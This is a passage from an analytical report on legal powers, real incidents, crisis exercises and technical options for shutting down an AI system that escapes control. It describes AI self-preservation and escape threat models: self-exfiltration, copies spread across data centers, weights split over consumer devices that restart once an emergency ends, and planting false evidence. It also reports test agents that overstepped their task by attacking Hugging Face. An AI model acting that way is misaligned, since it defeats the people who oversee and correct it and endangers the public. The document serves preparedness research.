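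The United Kingdom has no AI shutdown law, and its government rejected the kill-switch amendment mentioned earlier, but its general emergency powers are wide. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting energy supplies or communications. The regulations can allow officials to confiscate or destroy property, so they could presumably cover a data center. They must be necessary and proportionate, and they lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. The Communications Act 2003 also lets ministers order the suspension of a telecom company's service to protect public safety or national security. Britain has a clearer legal basis than the United States for an improvised shutdown, but neither act contains a procedure for AI.

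Chinese law gives officials the most direct control. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a provider's service if it breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the violation is serious. The Cybersecurity Law permits temporary restrictions on network communications in specific areas, with approval from the State Council, the national cabinet. Under the Emergency Response Law, authorities dealing with a public security incident can control buildings, equipment and the electricity supply in a specific area. This comes closest to a power to cut electricity to a data center, although lawmakers did not write it with AI in mind. These powers would shorten the legal delay, but officials would still have to notice the incident and find the machines.

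All these powers apply only within the jurisdiction that holds them. The European Union can bar an American model from its market and fine its provider, but it cannot switch off a data center in Texas.

### Objections to kill-switch mandates

The main political objection to giving a government the power to shut down a model is that it could abuse that power, using it against a company it disliked or one whose products helped its critics. The AI Kill Switch Act limits this by requiring a specific kind of incident and a report to Congress, and by letting companies challenge an order in court. These limits are useful but weaker than they look, because the definition of loss of control is broad and an order can take effect long before a court rules. A wrongly suspended company might lose its customers before it won its case. California's proposal is better on this point, since it requires compelling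 evidence and the least restrictive measure. Leaving the decision to the company, as Kennedy proposes, avoids most government abuse but provides no remedy when the company is unwilling to act.

Hackers could also misuse a kill switch, as critics of remotely disabled chips have warned. A rival state that gained access to one could stop AI services throughout an economy. The risk depends on the design. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would send a shutdown order to the company, whose staff would carry it out, so an attacker would have to break into each company or deceive its employees. Companies that serve models already have ways to stop them, so the bill would not necessarily add a new weakness. A single switch for many companies would act faster but would be a much more valuable target.

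False alarms are harder to avoid, because real emergencies should be rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials review 10,000 worrying reports, of which 10 involve real loss of control. If they catch all 10 but wrongly flag 1% of the rest, they will raise about 100 false alarms. If they shut down a model every time, only about one shutdown in 11 would be justified. This is a good argument for starting with measures that are easy to reverse, such as slowing the model or suspending one account. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the department must consider a graduated system like this, including moving users to a backup or an earlier version of the model. However, starting with milder measures delays a full shutdown, and a hostile system could use the delay to escape.

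Paul's objection was about how much of the economy a mandate would cover. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. The AI Kill Switch Act would not require this, because its revenue and computing thresholds exclude nearly every business that merely uses AI. But if the software ran on a covered model, shutting down that model would stop the software too, so the doctors would need a fallback even though the Act did not regulate them.

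Supporters argue that a mandate would also help business. One, quoted in a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, predicts that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release products faster and win customers in riskier fields. This is plausible because customers may prefer a system they can stop, but it is only a supporter's prediction. If the switch were so profitable, developers might not need a legal requirement to build it. The better reason for a mandate is that much of the benefit goes to non-customers, such as hospitals that an escaped agent might attack.

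TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* notes that developers might find a kill switch difficult to build. Stopping copies that customers run on their own hardware is harder, because it requires technical access or the customers' cooperation. A law could make developers keep that access as a condition of licensing a model. In the Brown example, such access would have let the developer stop the agent, unless the agent had disabled it. The access would also have given the developer power over its customer's business, which many customers would object to.

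## What happened when models and data centers were actually shut off

No one is known to have shut down an AI system that was working to stay on. But governments and companies have withdrawn models, stopped agents and cut the power to whole data centers for other reasons, and those cases show how long it takes to detect a problem, decide what to do and act. The two most relevant cases happened in the summer of 2026. In June, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest Claude models. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, and OpenAI took more than a week to realize it.

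### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a few trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the treasury secretary, who spoke to him the same day.

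The next day's events are unusually well documented. The times below are in US Eastern Time and come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and service notices copied by IsDown (2026), an outage-tracking website.

| 12 June 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, without success |
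| 1:00 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a Commerce Department letter imposing export controls |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended access |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon's cloud business announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions |
| About 10:00 pm | Users have lost access |

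The letter barred foreign nationals from using either model without a license, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realized that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told him that was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

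Anthropic cut off users around the world a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. The technical work may have been faster, since Amodei spent part of that evening on the phone to officials. Officials had taken much longer to send the letter after Amazon's warning. Even if the warning came as late as midnight on 11 June, users lost access 22 hours later. In the earlier escape example, the second copy was running after 14.4 hours. If Amazon had been warning about a model just starting to copy itself at that pace, the second copy would have been running before officials finished their day of calls and negotiation, although Anthropic's part alone would have taken less than 14.4 hours.

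These figures come from a company that cooperated. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening. A company that refused, or that had lost control of its own model, would have taken longer.

The order also restricted only who could use the models. Anthropic kept the weights and the chips, and its staff who were US citizens could lawfully have continued to run both models. Restricting access is a reasonable way to keep a model away from hackers, but it would do little about a model causing harm from inside its developer's own network, because there are no customers there to cut off.

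### Whether the order was lawful and justified

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. To cover foreigners inside the United States, the order had to treat their access as a release of technology, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that Anthropic was releasing anything. Users receive answers without seeing the model's weights or code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter applied to nearly all foreigners, although it cited a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China.

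The government's best reply is that users can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. According to the essay, this reply is weak because the rules do not treat the mere possibility of extracting technology as a release.

Anthropic complied before any court had ruled on the question. Lutnick's letter had warned of criminal and civil penalties, which was enough to make the company comply. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, 11 days after the models went offline. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Skipping such a review is sensible in an emergency, but it removes a chance to catch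 a mistake.

The order may well have been a mistake. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes testing other models on the software flaws in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was out of proportion. Other security experts wrote an open letter pointing out that competing models had the same weakness. An administration official told Axios that no other model matched Mythos's capabilities, which would make a gap in its safeguards more serious. That is a fair argument for caution with the model in general, but it doesn't show that this jailbreak gave anyone access to those capabilities.

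### What the suspension cost and how it ended

The shutdown quickly disrupted customers who had built Fable into their own software. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) records that by early the next morning, the web hosting company Netlify was reporting that its customers' requests to the model were failing. British users lost access without warning, and an article on Mondaq, a legal website, notes that Anthropic's standard terms exclude liability for losses from a suspension like this one. Organizations that used Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems lost access at the same time as the hackers the government was worried about.

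Some customers may not have known they were affected. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to search for internal tools and automated agents that might still be sending requests to the suspended models (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Some software automatically adopts the latest model, the firm warned, so a business can come to depend on a model that nobody there chose.

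Even so, this shutdown was less disruptive than one that a serious emergency might require. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could fall back on a slightly less capable one. Fable and Mythos 5 had also been out for only three days, too short a time for many businesses to have reorganized their work around them. Withdrawing a model that companies had used for a year, together with every similar model, would be far more disruptive. There is no published measurement of Anthropic's lost revenue. A cloud analyst told Fortune (2026) that the order could discourage research, because other developers might hesitate to release models that the government could withdraw overnight.

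The suspension ended through negotiation. Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by 14 June, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. According to a US official, the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, rejected the company's first fixes as inadequate. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. *Is Anthropic down?* (Pingoru, 2026) puts the suspension at 19 days.

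In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing. It also added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier does this more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

Anthropic restored the models in a day because it still had the weights. That is convenient after a false alarm, but if the danger were real, the company holding the weights would have a strong commercial reason to restore the model.

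### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. Because the test was internal, there was no customer access to revoke. Hugging Face noticed the attack first. The dates in the table come from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

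| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins | 0 |
| About 13 July | Hugging Face ends the attack, two days after detecting it | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent without knowing whose it was; OpenAI asks whether it was affected too | 5 |
| 19 July | OpenAI discovers an attack on its own systems, connects it with its tests and starts revoking credentials | 8 |
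| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, learns that it already has, and realizes that its own agents were responsible | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly | 10 |

Hugging Face locked the agents out of its own systems fairly quickly. But it couldn't stop the agents themselves, because they were running on someone else's machines and it didn't know whose. OpenAI controlled those machines and could have stopped the agents at any time, but it didn't know it needed to. The Journal reported that the agents appeared to have been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them.

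OpenAI responded to Hugging Face's public disclosure the same day, but thought it might be another victim. A routine request about credentials revealed the connection four days later. Hugging Face had also reported the break-in to law enforcement. Neither company was trying to hide anything, but each had only part of the evidence.

If the agents had been copying themselves to other machines, eight days would have been far too slow. That is about 192 hours, compared with 14.4 in the earlier example. Hugging Face's two days would also have been too slow. The 35-second stop system that OpenAI has since built would have saved almost no time in July, because nearly all the delay came before anyone at OpenAI knew there was something to stop.

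Better monitoring might have shortened this delay. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the guardrails on the company's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This is OpenAI's own judgment in hindsight, but if it is right, the company already had suitable guardrails and was not using them in its riskiest tests. OpenAI now plans to extend monitoring of the agents' reasoning and centralize its incident response.

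Working out what the agents had done took even longer than finding them. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check the agents' actions in its own network, Hugging Face's and elsewhere (OpenAI (2026)). It also asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organization, to study how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), both reports appeared on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began. In a real escape, officials would have to decide whether to keep emergency measures in place long before anyone had such a complete account.

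Hugging Face ended the attack with help from an open-weight Chinese model, according to the Journal. A general order to suspend AI services in an emergency could take similar tools away from defenders, as the June order took Mythos away from its users. Defenders running an open-weight model on their own machines would be less affected because they don't depend on a provider that can be ordered to cut off access, which is also why such models are hard to control.

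### Data centers that lost the grid

Cutting the electricity to a data center does not require the developer to notice anything, but backup power can prevent the shutdown, as it did in the two recent events that Colgan and colleagues cite. The best-documented event of this kind happened in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers.

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a device that protects equipment from lightning failed on a 230-kilovolt power line in Northern Virginia. Automatic switches repeatedly tried to put the line back into service, and the voltage dipped six times in less than 90 seconds. About 60 data centers moved to backup power, and demand on the grid fell by roughly 1,500 MW. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, found that the data centers' own protective equipment had disconnected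 them, not the utility. Some of these systems count voltage dips, and after three within a minute they transfer the building to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand.

If a utility had deliberately cut power to the same buildings, the computers would also have kept running on generators. In the earlier escape example, the decision to shut down came after 10 hours. If officials then cut the grid supply and waited for 12 hours' worth of fuel to run out, the machines would stop after 22 hours, which is 7.6 hours after the second copy started.

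More encouragingly, the event suggests that the grid could probably cope with abruptly losing its largest AI site, New Carlisle. That site would draw about 1,240 MW with cooling, somewhat less than the demand the grid lost that evening. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage, and operators had to adjust their equipment to bring it down, but the grid remained stable. Disconnecting many large sites at once would be riskier, and a widely used model might be running in all of them.

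Backup power sometimes fails. When a violent storm hit Northern Virginia on 29 June 2012, several Amazon data centers lost grid power, and the generators at one of them did not produce stable power. According to Amazon, the batteries ran down and servers began to stop about seven minutes after the building's final loss of grid power. Staff restored power to the whole building 20 minutes later, but most of the affected customers' servers took about three more hours to come back. Netflix and Instagram were among the services that went down. An AI site without generators or batteries for its chips, such as Microsoft's in Atlanta, would stop even faster.

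In both cases, the staff were trying to keep the power on, but no AI system was. Data center technicians train to keep machines running and to restart them quickly when they stop. Officials who cut the supply without contacting the site could therefore find the staff working against them just by doing their jobs. The same staff could switch off the generators within minutes if someone with authority explained why.

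### Fires and attacks

People have also deliberately cut power to entire data centers, usually because of a fire. On 15 October 2022, batteries caught fire at a data center that SK C&C operated in Pangyo, near Seoul. About an hour and a half later, SK C&C cut all power to the building so that firefighters could safely use water. The power cut took down most of Kakao's services, including its payment and taxi services and the messaging app that nearly everyone in South Korea uses. Kakao needed more than five days to restore everything.

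An hour and a half is enough to stop the escape in the example with almost 13 hours to spare. But a fire is easy to detect, and nobody needs persuading that it is dangerous. Firefighters also have clear authority to demand a shutdown, and the operator shares their interest in saving the building. None of these advantages would apply to an escaping AI system. The case does show that physically shutting down a large site is quick once everyone agrees to do it, even when millions of people depend on it.

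Attackers do not need the operator's agreement to disable a data center. In the early hours of 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A strike near a third AWS data center, in Bahrain, damaged it too. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* describes this as possibly the first time anyone had targeted data centers in a war.

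AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Local authorities also cut the power at one site in the Emirates to contain a fire, if the timeline in The Network DNA's *AWS data centers hit by drone strikes* (2026) is correct. Banks, payment companies, and ride-hailing and delivery services had partial or full outages.

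The damage was so disruptive because it affected several buildings at once. Cloud companies divide each region into separate groups of data centers so customers can keep working if one group fails. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the strikes defeated this safeguard. Iran hit the sites again later in the war. During a subsequent truce, AWS still expected to need months to fully restore its two Gulf regions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (2026).

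Destroying the machines works faster and does more lasting damage than any other method considered here, and it needs no court order or help from the owner. But the attacker has to know which building to hit, and attacking one in another country is an act of war. If private citizens tried it in their own country, the police would try to stop them. In 2021 a US court sentenced a Texas man, Seth Pendley, to ten years in prison for plotting to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia. The law protects data centers regardless of what is running inside, which makes an unauthorized shutdown harder even when there is a good reason for it.

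Outsiders also can't easily tell which AI systems a strike has stopped. The US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, but it has not disclosed whether the Gulf strikes affected its operations. Officials who ordered a data center destroyed to stop a particular model would need other evidence that the model had been running only there.

Within days, AWS was advising customers of the damaged data centers to move their work to other regions. A bank that already had a copy of its data elsewhere could resume much sooner than one that did not. None of the damaged buildings is known to have held an AI system that was trying to survive, but a system that expected a drone attack could prepare in the same way, by placing a copy of its weights in another country.

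## What crisis exercises and response studies found

The shutdowns described so far involved models and buildings with known operators. An AI system that had already spread to many owners' machines in several countries would be harder to stop. Because there is no recorded case of anyone having to stop one, the evidence comes from crisis exercises and desk studies, most of them by RAND.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

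*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025. Players took the parts of senior officials on the National Security Council committee that advises the US president. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those played together in the fourth run. The other 33 players were analysts from RAND and other research organizations.

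In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

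In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favored | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Adversary |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| A rogue AI | Quickly lock down networks to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

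The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation. If officials blamed China for something an AI had done, they might start a war with the country whose help they most needed. A hostile AI would have an obvious reason to plant evidence pointing to someone else.

A week of uncertainty is realistic. After the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI took nine days to realize that its own agents were responsible. Players in all four runs suggested that the government invest in tracing such attacks faster.

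They also looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. It is encouraging that they would isolate suspect data centers before knowing who was behind the attack.

But the players didn't know what to switch off. They wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug. Without one, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which doesn't identify individual buildings. Even cutting a site's grid connection, the last of the six steps that Colgan and colleagues describe, requires knowing where the site is. The players also doubted that the government could shut down large numbers of robots and vehicles, many of them foreign-made. Some suggested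 building physical switches into them in case an attacker had compromised the software.

In the second turn, the players' ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks, so officials might have no reliable way to give orders. All four groups thought a back channel to China would help if diplomats set it up before a crisis. Two groups discussed how the public would react, and they disagreed about what to ask people to do. Some players wanted citizens to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that citizens would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

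### Limits of the exercises

Many players thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible. This is weak evidence about a real escape, because RAND decided in advance how far the agents had spread. An exercise can't show how often a shutdown would work, but it can reveal that officials lack a list, a phone number or a plan, and those gaps would also matter in a much milder crisis.

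The scenario also required the agents to spread extremely well within a week. A copy of the model in the earlier hardware example needs 32 H100 chips, too many to fit in a drone, so it would have to control drones remotely from a data center. Isolating that data center could stop many drones at once. Agents small enough to run on the drones would be harder to remove but probably less capable.

Other loss-of-control scenarios might lead to different advice. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) sorts them by whether the dangerous capability is concentrated or widely spread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun improving itself. These distinctions give eight combinations. Robot Insurgency involves widely spread agents and physical damage, so it covers at most two of them.

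Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND ran seven Societal Warfare games with a different scenario, in which China exploited Americans' grievances about AI and later attacked AI infrastructure. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the games, players again struggled to identify the attacker and choose a response in time. Both exercises used the same format, so the repeated finding is less persuasive than it would be if it came from an unrelated group.

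AI companies also rehearse crises. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, describes executives preparing for a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the Internet, or power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. The planning focuses on educating members of Congress, which may influence later laws but would not help find or stop a rogue system. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios that it does not treat as inevitable.

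Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, objects that American debates about cybersecurity have repeated the same pattern for thirty years, in which planners treat a catastrophe as inevitable and assume the public will panic, and news media then treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, partly supports him, finding that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations, though he expects AI to change the reasons for this, some more than others. Lawson is right that rehearsing a disaster doesn't make it more likely, but preparing for one can still be worthwhile if the preparation is cheap and also helps with ordinary cyberattacks.

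### Options with worldwide reach

Michael Vermeer, a coauthor of the report on Robot Insurgency, has studied what a government might try if local shutdowns were not enough. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three options that could reach the whole world and that the United States might be able to use quickly and alone. It excludes cutting power to individual data centers because that is a local measure.

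His paper assumes an extreme case in which an AI is spread around the world, or soon will be, and imminently threatens people's well-being and the survival of the US government. The AI may also be able to function without human maintainers, in which case withholding repairs would not stop it.

The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The United States would detonate nuclear warheads in space, and the resulting pulses would induce high voltages in electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the field reaches about 50,000 volts per meter, enough to induce

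50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts in an antenna one centimeter long.

That could destroy small components connected to the antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to about a tenth, which would leave 50 volts in the same antenna. Many large data centers have similar shielding, and modern electronics often include some protection against voltage spikes. Vermeer thinks nobody could know the real effect without setting off a pulse.

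It would also take a great many warheads. One detonation produces a field of at least three-quarters of full strength over roughly 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 of them. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land, and covering just a tenth of it would take

15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 detonations,

with pauses of unknown length to let the atmosphere recover.

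An electromagnetic pulse from nuclear detonations would probably do more harm to power grids than to the chips inside data centers, so it would be an extremely destructive way to cut the electricity. Data centers whose generators survived could keep running for a while, while people would lose the power, communications and computers they needed to fight what remained of the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable. If officials knew where the AI was running, cutting the power to a group of data centers or a region would do less damage.

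### Shutting down the Internet

An Internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies, but it would not remove existing copies. Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the Internet, all difficult because it has no central switch.

The first would attack routing. The Internet consists of many separate networks, each of which announces the addresses it can reach to other networks. If all the largest networks withdrew these announcements together, most of the Internet would become unreachable. But many of those networks are outside the United States, so the US government would have to gain control of companies abroad almost simultaneously. A capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks.

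Another possibility is to disable the domain name system, which converts website names into numerical addresses. This is the easier of the two software approaches because the system depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organizations, nine of them based in the United States. However, other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. In the earlier escape example, the second copy was running sooner than that, after 14.4 hours. An AI could also avoid the system entirely by storing the numerical addresses, which would be much less convenient for people to do.

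Physically disconnecting the Internet would mean disabling undersea cables and exchange points, the buildings where networks connect. There are more than 1,500 active exchange points by one count, and more than 600 cables in use or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still work, so he expects traffic to slow but not stop.

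Slowing the traffic could still be useful against a large model. At 100 million bits a second, the slower speed in the earlier escape example, copying the weights takes nearly two days, but a 10-kilobyte message takes less than a thousandth of a second. A partial shutdown could therefore delay new copies for days but barely affect how existing copies coordinate.

Shutting down the Internet would do enormous harm, because payments, industrial controls, emergency services, traffic systems and the military all depend on it. Gruetzemacher warns that even a few days without digital infrastructure could cause a supply-chain catastrophe. He considers losing electricity more dangerous, and expects a widespread shutdown of power and production to disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Cutting off natural gas in a cold winter could be especially harmful. Neither he nor Vermeer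 estimates the harm in money or lives, so a government could not use their work to calculate when a shutdown was justified.

### Using AI against the rogue system

Vermeer's third option is to use specialized AI tools against the rogue AI. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto the computers the rogue AI was using and take up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. The other, hunter/killer AI, would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Both would have to break into machines that the rogue AI already controlled.

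These tools would damage infrastructure less than a pulse or an Internet shutdown would, but they have serious problems. Digital vermin would take processing power from the computers' rightful owners, such as hospitals and banks, as well as from the rogue AI. An off switch would let people stop the vermin afterward, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. A hunter/killer AI might need as much independence as its target to win, and people could then lose control of it too. The best model available for building one might be another copy of the model that escaped.

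The hunter would have a substantial advantage in computing power, because its operators could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have to rely on stolen machines. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other options he considers, but he calls them highly speculative.

He also suggests combining the options by using the AI tools first, then shutting down the Internet, and using a pulse as the last resort. The tools must go first because they need the network to reach the infected machines, but waiting for them to finish would give the rogue AI more time to spread.

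Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. He recommends preventing such a crisis and planning with other countries beforehand, so that many local and national responses could replace one drastic American action. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better protection for model weights, which would make it harder for a system to spread.

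### Matching the response to the incident

Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, covers the large gap between stopping one program and shutting down the world's infrastructure. He lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI system would need in order to operate worldwide, ranked roughly by how much damage shutting them down would do: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, production, and electricity. The system could survive in one region with only some of these. The list omits human workers, although today's AI systems depend on them far more than on robots.

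He then divides the responses into three classes.

| Class | Scale | Against a hostile system | After an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One facility at most | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, countermeasure AI | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, required human approval |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying computing power, international action | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting national networks, limits on computing |
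| 2 | Widespread infrastructure shutdown | Cutting off power and production despite catastrophic damage | Shutdowns in several countries, separating cross-border infrastructure |

The measures for accidents resemble the rules that halt stock trading during a crash or the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. Engineers set limits in advance, and circuit breakers disconnect the system automatically when something exceeds them. Gruetzemacher wants the circuit breakers to disconnect it by default if they fail, too. That is sensible for one model or data center, but he accepts that automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, where a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe.

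Against a hostile system, officials would move up the response classes one at a time. The best opportunity to stop it, which Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, is soon after an escape, when the system is capable but still relies on a few identifiable machines and has no backup copies. A Class 0 response might be enough then. He expects the next step up to be large, because an incident that has spread beyond one data center has probably reached far more than two or three.

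Officials who followed his rule for moving up a class could miss this opportunity. He suggests that a more severe response is justified once the damage from the incident exceeds roughly the damage the response would cause. But a system is easiest to stop when it has just escaped, and by then it may have done no damage at all. It would be better for officials to compare the damage from the response with the damage they expect if they do nothing, even though that is harder to estimate.

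The framework also doesn't cover how officials would detect an incident or verify what was happening, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that they might not be able to tell an accident from a hostile system. The exercise players wanted a way to make much the same distinction. Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, so the two should not count as entirely independent sources where they agree.

### Removing the threat before restoring power

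Officials would have to remove a hostile system's dormant copies before restoring networks and electricity. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program to monitor the news. When reports suggest that the emergency is ending, the program reassembles the weights and restarts the AI with information about how people responded the first time.

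Storing the weights would be the easy part. If each device held 10 gigabytes, the 2-terabyte example model would need only

2,000 / 10 = 200 devices.

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that running the model across those devices would be extremely slow. The AI would do better to use them only for storage and move the weights to a data center later. Defenders could therefore focus on inspecting data centers before turning them back on, instead of searching every phone.

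He recommends restarting systems in a restricted safe mode while technicians check them. The safest option would be to leave the networks off until new equipment had replaced the old, but he doubts governments would do this unless the damage was already close to existential.

How long it takes to remove the AI affects whether a shutdown is worth starting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an Internet shutdown costs $20 billion a day and would prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe. If removal takes 10 days, the shutdown costs $200 billion and is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe is above 20%. If removal takes 30 days, the cost is $600 billion and the threshold rises to 60%. The real threshold could rise faster, because each extra day would probably do more harm than the last as food, medicine and fuel ran out.

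### Whether preparation would deter an AI

Gruetzemacher argues that governments should prepare society to survive a shutdown by protecting supplies of food, medicine and electricity, so that leaders would be more willing to order one when necessary. He also thinks this preparation would deter a hostile AI by making the threat of a shutdown more credible and a takeover harder to plan.

The first part of the argument is persuasive because a less disruptive shutdown is justified on weaker evidence, as in the earlier calculation, and a false alarm does less harm. This reasoning doesn't depend on the AI being afraid of anything, and the same preparations would help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack.

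Deterrence has much less support. It works only if the AI knows about the preparations, believes that leaders would use them, and would rather leave people in control than risk being shut down. An AI that expected its developer to replace it soon might have little to lose by trying to take control, and Gruetzemacher accepts that such a system might take significant risks. A more patient AI could respond by hiding better or spreading more copies before it acted. The threat of shutdown would not prevent accidents, because they involve no hostile plan to deter.

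He would also make some shutdowns impossible to block with software alone. For example, large power plants would have physical switches under human control, and robots would stop working unless they regularly received cryptographic permission from people. These measures would help even if the AI ignored every threat. *hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about a related RAND proposal, points out that defenses able to stop a superintelligent AI would also protect against a criminal, hostile state or company using such an AI. They would therefore be useful before anyone had identified the attacker. However, nobody has shown that they would work against a superintelligence.

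Preparation could make physical containment harder. Gruetzemacher's priorities include redundant power infrastructure, but extra generators and transmission lines that keep a hospital running could also keep a data center running. Engineers would have to put the two on separate circuits before the crisis so that officials could cut power to the data center alone.

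## Whether people would help an AI system stay running

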